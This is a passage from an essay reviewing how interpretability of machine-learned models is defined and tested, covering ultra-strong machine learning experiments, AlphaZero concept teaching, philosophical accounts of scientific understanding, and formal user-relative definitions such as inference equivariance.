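A learning program can invent an intermediate concept like *p1* to make its rules shorter, but it can't give the concept a meaningful name. In the first experiment, 78 students who knew Prolog answered seven questions about each of four family relations. Each student saw two relations with the intermediate concept and two without it. For "great-grandparent", using *p1* reduces eight rules to three. But this reduction had at most a small effect on scores, and only when "father" and "mother" also had meaningless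 names and students answered the questions before trying to name the relation (*p* = 0.09).

Students who correctly named a relation scored much higher. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Knowing the name may have helped them answer, or working out the answers may have helped them find the name. "Ancestor" had the lowest scores of the four relations even though its program has few rules. It is hard because its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor.

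The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a concept in an imaginary chemistry, and a learning program called Metagol found the rules from examples. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rules from the same examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one was right. These are the average scores out of 7, without that student:

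| Group | Before seeing the rules | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rules first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules immediately | – | 4.33 |

Practice can't explain most of the improvement, because the students who saw the rules immediately were taking the test for the first time and still scored far above 1.76. Including the successful student, who got full marks, would raise that figure only to about 2.0. Muggleton and colleagues call this result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

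It is less clear whether the students learned the rules. In the first experiment, the program appeared again on the page with the first question, despite the condition "without further sight". Muggleton and colleagues don't mention hiding the rules in the second experiment. If the students could look at the rules, their scores show that they could follow them, as in a test of forward simulation, but not that they could remember them. The students also already knew what a grandparent is, so Metagol may have helped them apply a familiar pattern in an unfamiliar setting, which is easier than learning a new idea.

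### An explanation that did harm

Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine-learned theory could also make people worse at a task. They first tested undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers on noughts and crosses, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each way of winning corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but most people won't notice.

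A program called MIPlain had learned a strategy for the original game. The strategy relies on pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. When a player can win in two moves, the right move leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other. To win in three moves, the player first makes one pair, which the opponent must block, and then makes two pairs.

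Ai and colleagues tested the players on 15 positions, trained them on nine others, and then gave them rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, and half the players also saw explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's strategy. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

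The explanations made no difference for positions that players could win in one move. For two-move wins, the players with explanations did better than the others (*p* = 0.028). For three-move wins, the two groups performed equally well before training, but the players with explanations got worse afterward (*p* = 0.005).

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on when an explanation can help. It is a more exact relative of Michie's human window. An explanation has to be simple enough to learn, and it has to save people effort when they use it:

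*E*<sub>ex</sub> < 0 if |*S*| > *B*(*M*(*E*), *H*)

*E*<sub>ex</sub> ≤ 0 if *Cog*(*M*(*E*), *x*) ≥ *CogP*(*E*, *M̄*, *φ*, *x*)

In the first condition, |*S*| is the number of programs that a learner might have to consider to find one like the theory, and *B* is the largest number that the group can handle. Ai and colleagues calculate it as

*B* = *m*<sup>*n*</sup> *p*<sup>(1+*j*)*n*</sup>,

where *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of basic concepts, *j* is the maximum number of conditions in a rule, and *n* is the number of rules that everybody in the group can understand. MIPlain has four templates, each with a conclusion and at most two conditions, and the researchers count two basic concepts: making a move and counting pairs. There are therefore 4 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 32 possible rules. A strategy with two rules is one of 32<sup>2</sup> = 1,024 possibilities, while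 one with four rules is one of 32<sup>4</sup>, or about a million.

The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules, so |*S*| is 32<sup>7</sup>, or about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two rules for online workers and four for a group of students. The three-move strategy exceeds both limits, so the condition predicts harm. The two-move strategy has two rules, which is within both limits.

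The second condition compares the mental effort of applying the theory with the effort of solving the problem without shortcuts. *Cog*(*M*(*E*), *x*) is the effort of using the theory to answer question *x*. *CogP* is the effort of answering it with a program that the algorithm *M̄* learned from the same examples using as few of the available basic concepts *φ* as possible. Effort is the number of symbols a person has to keep track of. A board scores 10 points, one for the board and one for each square. Working out one move scores 34 points: 12 for the question, which contains one board, 21 for the answer, which contains two, and 1 for confirming that the move is allowed.

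For a two-move win, counting pairs takes less work than imagining every reply by the opponent, so the explanation can help. For a one-move win, MIPlain's rule is to make a move that wins. Following this rule takes exactly as much work as solving the problem without an explanation, so the condition correctly predicts that the explanation won't help.

The results fit the window, but they support it less strongly than it seems, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same experiment. They based these limits on how much of the strategy participants could describe afterwards, and the student limit comes from only 13 people. Because *m*, *p* and *j* are the same on both sides of the first inequality, its large numbers show only that seven is more than two or four. A stricter test would set the limit in advance and then try strategies with, for example, three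 and five rules.

The reasoning behind the first condition is also a problem. The condition is based on the number of programs people would have to search through to discover the strategy. Ai and colleagues assume that people search even when they have the explanation, though they no longer need to. The harm might instead come from remembering half of a long explanation, which could be worse than relying on one's own judgement.

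### Explanations from language models

In the early studies, experts had to write templates that turned logical rules into ordinary language. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to automate this with large language models. A logic-learning program learned a strategy for finding a broken component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, and language models then turned the program's rules into explanations.

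A good test rules out about half of the possible faults, whatever its result. If *q* is the smaller share of the faults after the test divides them into two groups, the expected information is

*H*<sub>b</sub>(*q*) = −*q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* − (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*).

With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. Participants' scores measured how informative their chosen test was compared with the best one available. They practised on circuits, and the final assessment added problems about blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works well.

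Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 had no explanations, 62 had the language models' explanations, and 42 had short ones written by experts. The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly on any of the subjects. But language models acting as judges had rated the language models' explanations above the experts' templates from earlier studies, including the Island Game. Those templates had helped people learn some tasks in the earlier studies, so the judges' ratings predicted poorly which explanations help people learn.

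Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations outperformed both other groups on circuits. Ai and colleagues suggest that the automated explanations were too long for such a simple task, which fits the second condition of the cognitive window. But they tried several ways of dividing the participants, which makes it easier to find a difference by chance. The automated explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models might do better.

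### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

People can read logical rules, but the knowledge of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is in the weights of a neural network. The program learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of AlphaZero's knowledge and teach it to people. They published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

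The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it considered best with worse ones. They looked for a direction in the network's activity, a vector *v*, by solving

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, with *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t* ≤ *T*.

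Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> lists the activity of one layer's units after *t* moves of the best continuation, *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> does the same for a worse one, and *T* is the number of moves considered. ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, and minimising it makes most of those numbers zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. The resulting concept is more active in the best continuation than in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

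This produced many candidate concepts, some of which applied to only one position. To find out which were teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They selected a version that chose the same move as the full program in less than 20 percent of the positions that illustrated the concept, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

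The next filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then compared how well a concept could be rebuilt from *k* directions of each kind:

novelty = min<sub>*β*</sub> ‖*v* − Σ<sub>i</sub> *β*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub><sup>h</sup>‖² − min<sub>*γ*</sub> ‖*v* − Σ<sub>i</sub> *γ*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>‖².

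The *u*<sup>h</sup> are directions from human games, the *u*<sup>a</sup> are directions from AlphaZero's games, and *β* and *γ* are the weights that give the best fit. A positive score means AlphaZero's games explain the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also pass this filter, so a high score isn't proof that a concept is new to people.

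The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no verbal explanation or label for the concept, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
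| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 percent. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3, and worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to a central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

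These results are encouraging but don't establish that the grandmasters learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that puzzles vary in difficulty and that the lesson may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this priming. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test could settle the matter. The researchers used this kind of control for the computer students but not for the human ones.

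### Does better performance show understanding?

A person can get better at a task without being able to say what they have learned. Ai and colleagues asked another 30 of the online workers to describe their strategy for some of their moves. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 descriptions from people who had received explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. The researchers favored moves that people got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures probably understate what people knew. Still, most of the workers could not state the simple rule about pairs.

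The problem is greater in the chess study, because even Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the positions for one concept had in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from good examples. AlphaZero doesn't qualify as an ultra-strong learner under Michie's original criteria, because it doesn't produce hypotheses in symbolic form. The 2025 trial's definition accepts output in any format, so it can apply to neural networks, but it also drops the requirement for an explicit concept, which was central to mental fit.

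What the grandmasters learned was also about chess, not about AlphaZero. They may now find some of its moves, but they know no more about how its network arrives at them. The same can happen with explanations in words. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI system that discovers a scientific principle should be able to teach it to scientists, because this would be evidence that the system had found more than an uninterpretable correlation. But it also warns that a language model's persuasive explanation may not be the real basis for its conclusion. Scientists could still learn from such an explanation if it were correct about the science, and the system would then pass Michie's test. The test therefore measures whether an explanation is useful for the task, and faithfulness to the model needs a separate test.

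Conversely, a lack of improvement doesn't show that people failed to understand. Everybody in the Island Game could presumably understand the advice to make a winning move, but it had no effect because they already knew it. Likewise, a credit expert who already checks for missed payments and high debts would gain nothing from the bank's tree, even if they could recite it after one reading. To test this expert's understanding, the bank should use Muggleton and colleagues' measure of comprehensibility, which doesn't subtract a baseline, and count an answer as correct when it matches the tree's prediction.

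The explanatory effect thus depends heavily on who the students are. AlphaZero's puzzles would probably teach a beginner nothing, and Schut and colleagues chose world champions because the concepts might be just within a champion's reach. The bank's tree could help trainees but be useless to experts, and it could harm a trainee who remembers only half of it.

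## Definitions from physics, philosophy of science and psychology

A chess champion and a beginner will get very different amounts out of the same puzzles. If interpretability depends that much on the reader, a definition should either include the reader or give a reason for leaving them out. Physicists, philosophers of science and psychologists have handled this in different ways, and Newton's law of gravitation is a good model for comparing them:

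*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*².

Here *F* is the force with which two bodies attract each other, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant, about 6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup> in SI units. The law counts as a model because it is a fixed function that predicts a force from two masses and a distance, even though no learning algorithm produced it.

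### Form and scientific content

Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size, so they apply the same definitions to both. They define interpretability as whether people can understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as whether people can then connect those workings to what they already know about the subject.

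Gambhir and colleagues use Newton's law of gravity as their main example of why interpretability depends mostly on form. If *G* were 1, gravity would be about 15 billion times stronger, but the law would be just as interpretable. A reader could still see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Gambhir and colleagues add that one can predict closed orbits, in which a planet keeps retracing the same path, from the law's structure alone.

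A standard result in mechanics shows why *G* doesn't matter here. If the force is proportional to 1/*r*<sup>*p*</sup> and the orbit is nearly circular, the planet's nearest and farthest points from the Sun are separated by an angle of

180° / √(3 − *p*).

With *p* = 2, the angle is 180 degrees, so the planet returns to its nearest point after exactly one turn and the orbit closes. With *p* = 2.1, the angle is about 190 degrees, and the nearest point shifts by almost 20 degrees each time. *G* doesn't appear in the formula.

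But *p* is also a number, and it belongs to the form of Newton's law only because the law fixes it at 2. If a program fitted *p* to astronomical data, *p* would be a parameter like *G*, and whether orbits close would depend on its value. The boundary between form and parameters therefore depends partly on how someone chooses to write the model.

Gambhir and colleagues say "primarily" because special values, such as zero, can make a model simpler. This exception matters far more for neural networks than for Newton's law. If training sets most of a network's weights to zero, a person may be able to trace what remains, but you can't tell this from the layout alone, because two networks with the same layout can have very different weights.

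The two properties give four combinations:

| | Explainable | Not explainable |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable** | Newton's law, small decision trees | Formulas for the density of dark matter halos |
| **Not interpretable** | In general, nothing | Commercial language models that users can't inspect |

Dark matter halos are the clouds of invisible matter around galaxies. Astronomers have formulas for how a halo's density changes with distance from its centre, and they know what each parameter does to the curve, but they can't explain why halos have that shape.

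One cell is empty because people have to identify some part of a model before they can relate it to anything they know. For example, some predictions in particle physics involve calculations too complex to follow in full, but physicists can still recognise and explain parts of them. The boundaries between the categories are unclear. Gambhir and colleagues list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable. But they also say that its design uses the known evolutionary fact that parts of a protein that lie close together have related histories of mutation. By their own definitions, that makes AlphaFold partly explainable.

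Explainability also changes as knowledge changes. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for formulas and finds this one for the energy of two bodies of masses *M* and *m*:

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + *α*/*r*³.

Newton could have read this formula as easily as a physicist today, and seen that the extra term matters only when the bodies are close together. But he would have had to decide whether to attribute the term to the program's method of choosing simple formulas, trust the model less, or conclude that his own theory was incomplete. A modern physicist would recognise the term as similar to one in general relativity.

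### Form, ability or choice

Several other statements by Gambhir and colleagues are hard to reconcile with their emphasis on form. They describe interpretability as a statement about "a user's ability to compute, approximate, or describe the model". They call its definition subjective because the designer or user decides what they can interpret. They also regard both properties as "deliberate modeling choices" rather than something inherent in a model.

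They also make interpretability depend on access, since nobody can interpret a model they can't inspect, however simple it is. If a company hid Newton's law inside a program and sold only the answers, the law would not be interpretable to its customers, although its form would be unchanged.

Some of the conflict disappears if we consider a single reader. Changing the value of *G* doesn't affect how well a given physicist understands the law, but replacing the law with a network of a million weights does, greatly. The model's form explains why this physicist can understand the law but not the network, though it is still the physicist's ability that is being explained.

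The remark about choices is also compatible with this. A bank can choose to use a small tree, but not whether its loan officers can follow it. The claim that users decide what they can interpret is harder to defend because, as Rüping warned, users can be wrong about this.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

De Regt and Dieks, in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003; final version 2005), treat the user's ability as central to whether a theory is "intelligible". They write about scientific theories, not machine learning. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, de Regt later summarises the view by calling theories intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully.

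De Regt and Dieks also offer a test, which Ducheyne quotes and examines in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*. A theory is intelligible for scientists in a certain context if they "can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". In one of their examples, someone who thinks of a gas as molecules flying around in a container can see that squeezing it into a smaller space will make the molecules hit the walls more often, so the pressure will rise. This rough understanding guides the later calculations.

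One way to apply the test to Newton's law is to ask what would happen to the Earth if the Sun suddenly lost some mass. A physicist can answer immediately that the Earth would move outwards, because a weaker pull would bend its path less sharply. A student who has only learned to put numbers into the formula might calculate the new force accurately and still not know how the Earth would move. This student would do perfectly on forward simulation, which tests whether someone can work out the model's output, but would fail de Regt and Dieks's test.

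The test also shows that a simple form isn't always enough. Cosmologists use Newton's law to simulate how galaxies form, but Gambhir and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a galaxy's particular shape is often difficult even with such first principles. So a scientist may be able to recognise the law's consequences for one planet but not for billions of particles.

Changing *G* to 1 would leave the law intelligible to the physicist, as Gambhir and colleagues would expect, but it would change some of the law's qualitative consequences. Newton answered the objection that objects on Earth don't seem to attract each other by saying that the attraction is far too small for the senses to detect. If *G* were 1, two one-kilogram jars a metre apart would attract each other with a noticeable force of one newton, about the present weight of a small apple. Some of what a physicist understands about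 gravity therefore depends on the constant.

De Regt and Dieks deny that intelligibility is entirely subjective, because a scientific community teaches and assesses the relevant skills. De Regt revised the test for intelligibility in a 2017 book. Scientists need to recognise a theory's consequences only "in one or more of its representations", according to *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This fits the earlier point about trees and formulas, that one usable representation is enough to show that people can understand a model.

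The review also points out that the test is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it could still be intelligible in some other way. A regulator could therefore use the test to accept a bank's claim that its model is interpretable, but not to reject the claim.

### Huygens and the absurd theory

Ducheyne's objection to de Regt and Dieks comes from the history of Newton's theory. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens believed that bodies can move each other only by contact, and called the idea of gravitational attraction "absurd". He explained gravity by a rapidly circulating fluid that pushes objects towards the Earth. But he was one of Newton's most capable readers, and worked out how to test Newton's theory against his own.

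The test used pendulums. In 1672 and 1673, Jean Richer had found that a pendulum that beats once a second has to be shorter in Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris. Huygens thought the Earth's rotation fully explained this, because it counteracts gravity most strongly at the equator. Newton's theory includes a further effect, because rotation also flattens the Earth, and every particle of the flattened Earth attracts the pendulum. The theory therefore predicts a larger difference in pendulum length between the equator and other places. Good measurements were hard to get, and the question was settled in Newton's favour only in the eighteenth century.

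De Regt and Dieks wrote that understanding requires the right combination of skills and theoretical virtues, which are qualities, such as simplicity or being easy to visualise, that make a theory intelligible to its users. Ducheyne argues that this is too strong, because Huygens understood Newton's theory both qualitatively and quantitatively even though he rejected its central idea.

The objection undermines the further requirement that scientists find a theory's way of explaining things acceptable. It doesn't undermine the test itself, which Huygens passes because he could see what the theory implied for pendulums. This is a reason to define intelligibility by what people can do with a theory, regardless of whether they approve of it. In the physicists' terms, Huygens could interpret Newton's law but couldn't fully explain it, because attraction at a distance didn't fit the physics he accepted.

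### Gist and mechanism

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, bases its approach on fuzzy-trace theory, from experimental psychology. According to this theory, people store information in several forms at once, including a verbatim record of the details, such as "a 6.1342 percent chance of rain", and the gist, a simple meaning such as "essentially no chance of rain". People prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction.

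Extracting the gist can take expertise. In one of Broniatowski's examples, several classifiers sort online accounts into two equally common classes, malicious and harmless. One is right 52.4 percent of the time and another 26.7 percent. A computer scientist will see that the first is hardly better than chance and that reversing the second's answers would make it right 73.3 percent of the time, whereas a novice may think the second is worse.

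Broniatowski uses this theory to distinguish interpretability from explanation. A model is interpretable if people can work out what its output means, given their goals and values and the purpose of the system. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel. For the driver, the interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

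A medical example shows how an explanation can differ from an interpretation. A model estimates that a patient with a sore throat has a 5 to 10 percent chance of a bacterial infection, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms with their weights and shows how they add up to this probability. The interpretation is that antibiotics almost certainly wouldn't help and could have unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by making bacteria resistant. An experienced doctor might still prescribe them to an especially vulnerable patient.

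Now suppose an observatory uses Newton's law to forecast the path of an asteroid, and its program calculates that the asteroid will come no closer than 412,306 kilometres. In Broniatowski's terms, an explanation would give the law, the asteroid's starting position and the steps of the calculation. The interpretation for someone living nearby is "it will miss us". If that person sees this message but can't read the formula, the three accounts give different answers:

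| Account | Orbit specialist | Local resident |
|---|---|---|
| Gambhir and colleagues: the form is transparent | Yes | Yes, because the form is the same |
| Gambhir and colleagues: the user can describe the model | Yes | No |
| De Regt and Dieks: the user sees consequences of the law | Yes | No |
| Broniatowski: the user grasps what the output means | Yes | Yes |

If the observatory set *G* to 1, its forecast would be useless, but the resident might get an equally clear message, such as "it will hit us". Broniatowski requires an interpretation to serve the system's purpose. A false alarm doesn't do that, so accuracy has some role in his account, as it did in Sondhauss and Weihs's.

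Broniatowski nearly reverses the physicists' terms. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability covers describing how a model works, and explainability covers relating the model to background knowledge. But the background knowledge they mean is scientific and doesn't include a patient's dislike of side effects. They also think people must interpret a model before they can explain it, whereas Broniatowski's driver can interpret the warning light without knowing anything about fuel flow.

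The difference could matter in practice. American credit law, as Broniatowski notes, requires lenders to tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them. If the law instead required an "interpretable" decision, a lender could meet the physicists' definition by publishing its formula, or Broniatowski's by telling applicants what the refusal means and what they could do about it.

In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) reviewed the philosophical literature and found no agreement on a systematic distinction between interpretability and explainability. They mention another proposal, in which interpretation means making an existing explanation easier to understand by relating it to a second one. They think it more natural to treat the two terms as equivalent and define both through understanding. That avoids arguments about vocabulary, but one would still have to say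 whether a person understands the mechanism, its scientific basis or its practical meaning, since the asteroid's resident understands only the last.

### Depending on a person without being subjective

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, names two threats to the objectivity of explanations. One is that what counts as an explanation might depend entirely on who receives it. The other is that an explanation might not be true.

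Räz answers the first by distinguishing a harmless dependence on context from a radical one. An applicant refused a loan might ask for the smallest change that would have got it approved, while an engineer might ask why the algorithm included a test for missed payments. Their interests differ, so they want different information, but each question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who asks it. If the applicant's debts take 45 percent of their income and the tree's limit is 40, the answer to their question is to reduce that share to 40. The dependence would be radical if the applicant could also decide what counts as an answer, so that "your application arrived on a Friday" would be an explanation as long as it satisfied them.

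Beisbart and Räz similarly argue that people give different weight to different aspects of interpretability, but that whether someone has properly dealt with a particular aspect is a matter of "objective fact". They also warn against relying on the feeling of understanding, which hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence.

A staircase is a useful comparison. Most adults can climb an ordinary one, but a baby or someone in a wheelchair can't, so it makes no sense to ask whether the staircase is climbable without having some person in mind. Once we specify the person, the answer is a fact about the staircase and that person together. A man who is sure he can climb it may have to give up halfway, and someone else may get to the top after weeks of physiotherapy although the stairs haven't changed.

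Interpretability can depend on a person in the same way, which is why some formal definitions include the user. The bank can test whether a particular loan officer can say what its tree will predict, and the officer's own opinion doesn't settle it. The bank has to choose which people to test and what score is good enough, just as regulators have to choose a maximum height for steps in a building code. Those choices involve value judgements, and people can reasonably disagree about them, but the officers' scores are facts whichever pass mark the bank picks.

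Broniatowski's definition is a harder case because it includes people's values. Two patients with the same 5 to 10 percent chance of a bacterial infection may draw different conclusions if one mainly fears a missed infection and the other mainly fears side effects. What the number means to them is subjective in a way that climbing stairs isn't. Researchers could still ask patients what matters to them and test whether a display helps them choose accordingly.

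### Explanations that aren't true

Räz thinks that a good explanation must be both true and graspable, and that these requirements are in tension. A list of all of a neural network's weights, all its training data and every step of its training would be a true explanation of its output, but nobody could take it in. Omitting or simplifying details makes the explanation easier to grasp but usually less accurate.

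Beisbart and Räz describe a dilemma in which explanations of deep networks seem to be either too complicated to use or false. They suggest that people could insist on true explanations but accept a more modest kind of understanding based on simplified models, as long as they know where the simplifications are wrong. They admit this is controversial, because some philosophers think that understanding something is simply knowing a correct explanation of it, or coming close.

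De Regt puts less weight on truth. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he argues that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory be intelligible, not true, and that scientists can gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. Newton's law of gravitation gives him some support, because physicists still use it to understand why planets move as they do, even though general relativity has replaced it and it isn't strictly true.

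In machine learning, however, an explanation can be false about the world or about the model. The law of gravitation with *G* set to 1 is false about the world, but a physicist can still describe truthfully how that law works. A simplified explanation of a neural network may misdescribe the network, which is why Rudin objects to explaining black boxes. She prefers models simple enough to understand without a simplified substitute. Räz agrees that such models are better when they predict equally well, and recent results suggest that they often can for tabular data. When they predict less well, he says, a bank that switches to one avoids a false explanation of its model but ends up with a model that represents its borrowers less accurately.

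De Regt's argument is about the first kind of falsehood, so it doesn't justify the second. An applicant who gets a simplified account of the bank's network may find it completely intelligible and then pay off the wrong debt. Physicists can use Newton's law safely because they know when it fails, for example when two bodies are extremely close together. The applicant would likewise need to know when the simplified account fails.

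Räz points out that the bank may mislead laypeople if it doesn't tell them how a simplified explanation differs from the full one, but if it does, it may overwhelm them with the details it was trying to spare them. He suggests giving them the simplified version and access to an expert who can point out the differences that matter for their purposes. This would cost the bank much more than sending everyone the same letter.

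## Formal definitions that relate a model to a particular user

The expert in Räz's proposal has to know the applicant as well as the bank's model, because a simplification that is harmless for one person can mislead another. A mathematical definition of interpretability also has to include the person, unless it relies only on the model's structure. Pietro Barbiero and several co-authors have proposed a definition that includes the person, and have changed it twice. The three versions appear in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (August 2025), a paper on symmetries (January 2026), and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026).

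The central idea appeared earlier in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023), which treats interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person. A doctor may need an explanation to include the word "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to the patient.

Marconato and colleagues ask when people can safely use one of their own words for a quantity inside a machine. They imagine a person separately changing each thing they have a word for and watching how the machine's quantities respond. If a quantity inside the bank's neural network rises whenever an applicant's debts rise, and nothing else affects it, a loan officer can call it "debts". The name would mislead if the quantity also moved with the applicant's age, or if it rose with debts up to a point and then fell. Marconato and colleagues call a match that avoids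 both problems "alignment".

Even when a machine's quantities are aligned with a user's concepts, its model may not predict the same effects as the user does. In one example, a user knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. The machine has quantities aligned with the user's concepts of temperature and colour, but its model of the metal doesn't connect the two. The user can work out what heating does to the colour and then translate the result into the machine's terms, or translate "heat the metal" first and use the machine's model to predict the result. The colour changes in the first case but not in the second.

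### Two routes to a prediction

Barbiero and colleagues apply this comparison of routes to predictions in general. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of predicting (their "mental model"), and *τ* a translation from the model's terms into the user's. For an input *x*, one route is to let the model predict and then translate its answer, which gives *τ*(*m*(*x*)). The other is to translate the input and let the user predict, which gives *h*(*τ*(*x*)). In the 2025 paper, a model is interpretable for a user if

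*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every possible input *x*.

Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance. It resembles a perfect score on a forward-simulation test that includes every possible question.

Suppose a bank lends in euros and dollars, and its model uses two yes-or-no features to predict whether a borrower will default. *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the loan is in euros, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the borrower's income is in euros. The model outputs 1 (default) if only the loan or only the income is in euros, because a change in the exchange rate could then make the repayments unaffordable. Otherwise it outputs 0 (repayment).

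The loan setting is invented, but the structure comes from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. Their example has two users. A student can think only in weighted sums, so they give each feature some points and compare the total with a threshold. A researcher can also adjust the total when both features are present. For this model, the researcher can use the score

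*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2 × max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

and predict "defaults" when it is 1. The student tries giving one point for each "yes" and predicting "defaults" at one point or more.

| Loan in euros? | Income in euros? | Model's answer, translated | Researcher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | repays | repays | repays |
| No | Yes | defaults | defaults | defaults |
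| Yes | No | defaults | defaults | defaults |
| Yes | Yes | repays | repays | **defaults** |

In the third row, for example, the model receives (1, 0) and outputs 1, which translates as "defaults". On the other route, (1, 0) translates as "loan in euros, income in dollars". The researcher gives this a score of 1 and also predicts "defaults". The researcher's two routes agree in every row, but the student's two routes disagree in the last row.

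Different weights wouldn't help the student. Suppose they predict "defaults" whenever *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is positive. To match the model in all four rows, they would need

*b* ≤ 0, *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* > 0, *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* > 0 and *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* > 0, while adding the first and last gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

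Under the 2025 paper's definition, a model can be partially interpretable if the routes agree for only some inputs. The student is right in three of the four rows, but if 90 percent of the bank's applicants both earn and borrow in euros, the student is wrong about 90 percent of them. The degree of interpretability therefore depends on whether one counts possible applications or actual ones.

It also depends on the user's vocabulary. If the bank adds a feature called "currencies differ", the student can predict the model perfectly by giving that feature one point and ignoring the others. Bratko and Michie had made the same point about the attributes a user supplies to a rule-induction program.

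### Three problems and three more conditions

In the January 2026 paper, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user's ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. They describe three problems that inference equivariance leaves open and add a condition to solve each.

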